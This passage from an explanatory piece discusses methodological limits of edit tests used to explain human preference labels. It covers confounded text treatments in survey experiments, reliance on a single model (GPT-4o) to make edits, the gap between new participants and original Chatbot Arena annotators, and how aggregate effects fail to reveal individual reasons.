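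Fong and Grimmer reviewed articles in two leading political science journals and found 29 survey experiments that used texts in this way. In 66% of these, some other feature could have changed along with the one the researchers named. In 97%, the researchers used only one text for each condition, so the result might hold only for that wording.

They recommend using many different texts per condition and adjusting statistically for other features that might matter. In their own experiment, they used varied texts to tell Americans about existing US legal commitments to Hong Kong. This information increased support for the protesters there in both runs. More recently, Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose having a language model produce the texts and using its internal representation of them to separate the feature of interest from others.

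By this standard, the human test of jargon is stronger than a typical survey experiment because it used 100 different questions. But GPT-4o made all the edits. If it tends to write awkwardly when it adds technical terms, people may have rejected the awkwardness rather than the jargon in all 100 cases. Having several models and some human experts make the edits would reduce this risk.

### From new judgements back to the original labels

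An edit test measures how people choose now, but an explanation of a dataset is about choices other people made earlier. The participants who compared jargon with plain language judged answers to questions from Chatbot Arena visitors, not to their own. A nurse who asked Chatbot Arena about blood pressure might have welcomed terms that a recruited participant found irritating.

Researchers could narrow this gap by editing pairs from the dataset they want to explain. They could recruit people similar to the original annotators and have some judge the original pairs and others the edited ones. If the first group mostly reproduced the old labels, it would be more reasonable to assume that the original annotators would have judged the edited pairs as the second group did. None of the studies described here did this.

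Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure an average effect without showing what caused most individual labels. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators choose a detailed response, and that only 55 would choose it after an editor removed the extra detail. At least 15 of the 70 must have depended on the detail, but the number could be as high as 45 if all 30 annotators who rejected the detailed response would have chosen the shorter version. Both cases give the same totals, and nobody can observe what the same person would have chosen if they had seen the other version first.

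Edit tests also don't show why people reject an answer. Someone may reject an answer full of jargon because they find it hard to understand or because they find it pretentious, and they would choose the plain version in either case. Researchers could ask people for their reasons, though people may not know them well. They could also add a short definition after each technical term. If people then stop rejecting the answer, difficulty was probably the main problem. If people still reject it, they may object to the tone, or they may now find the answer too long.
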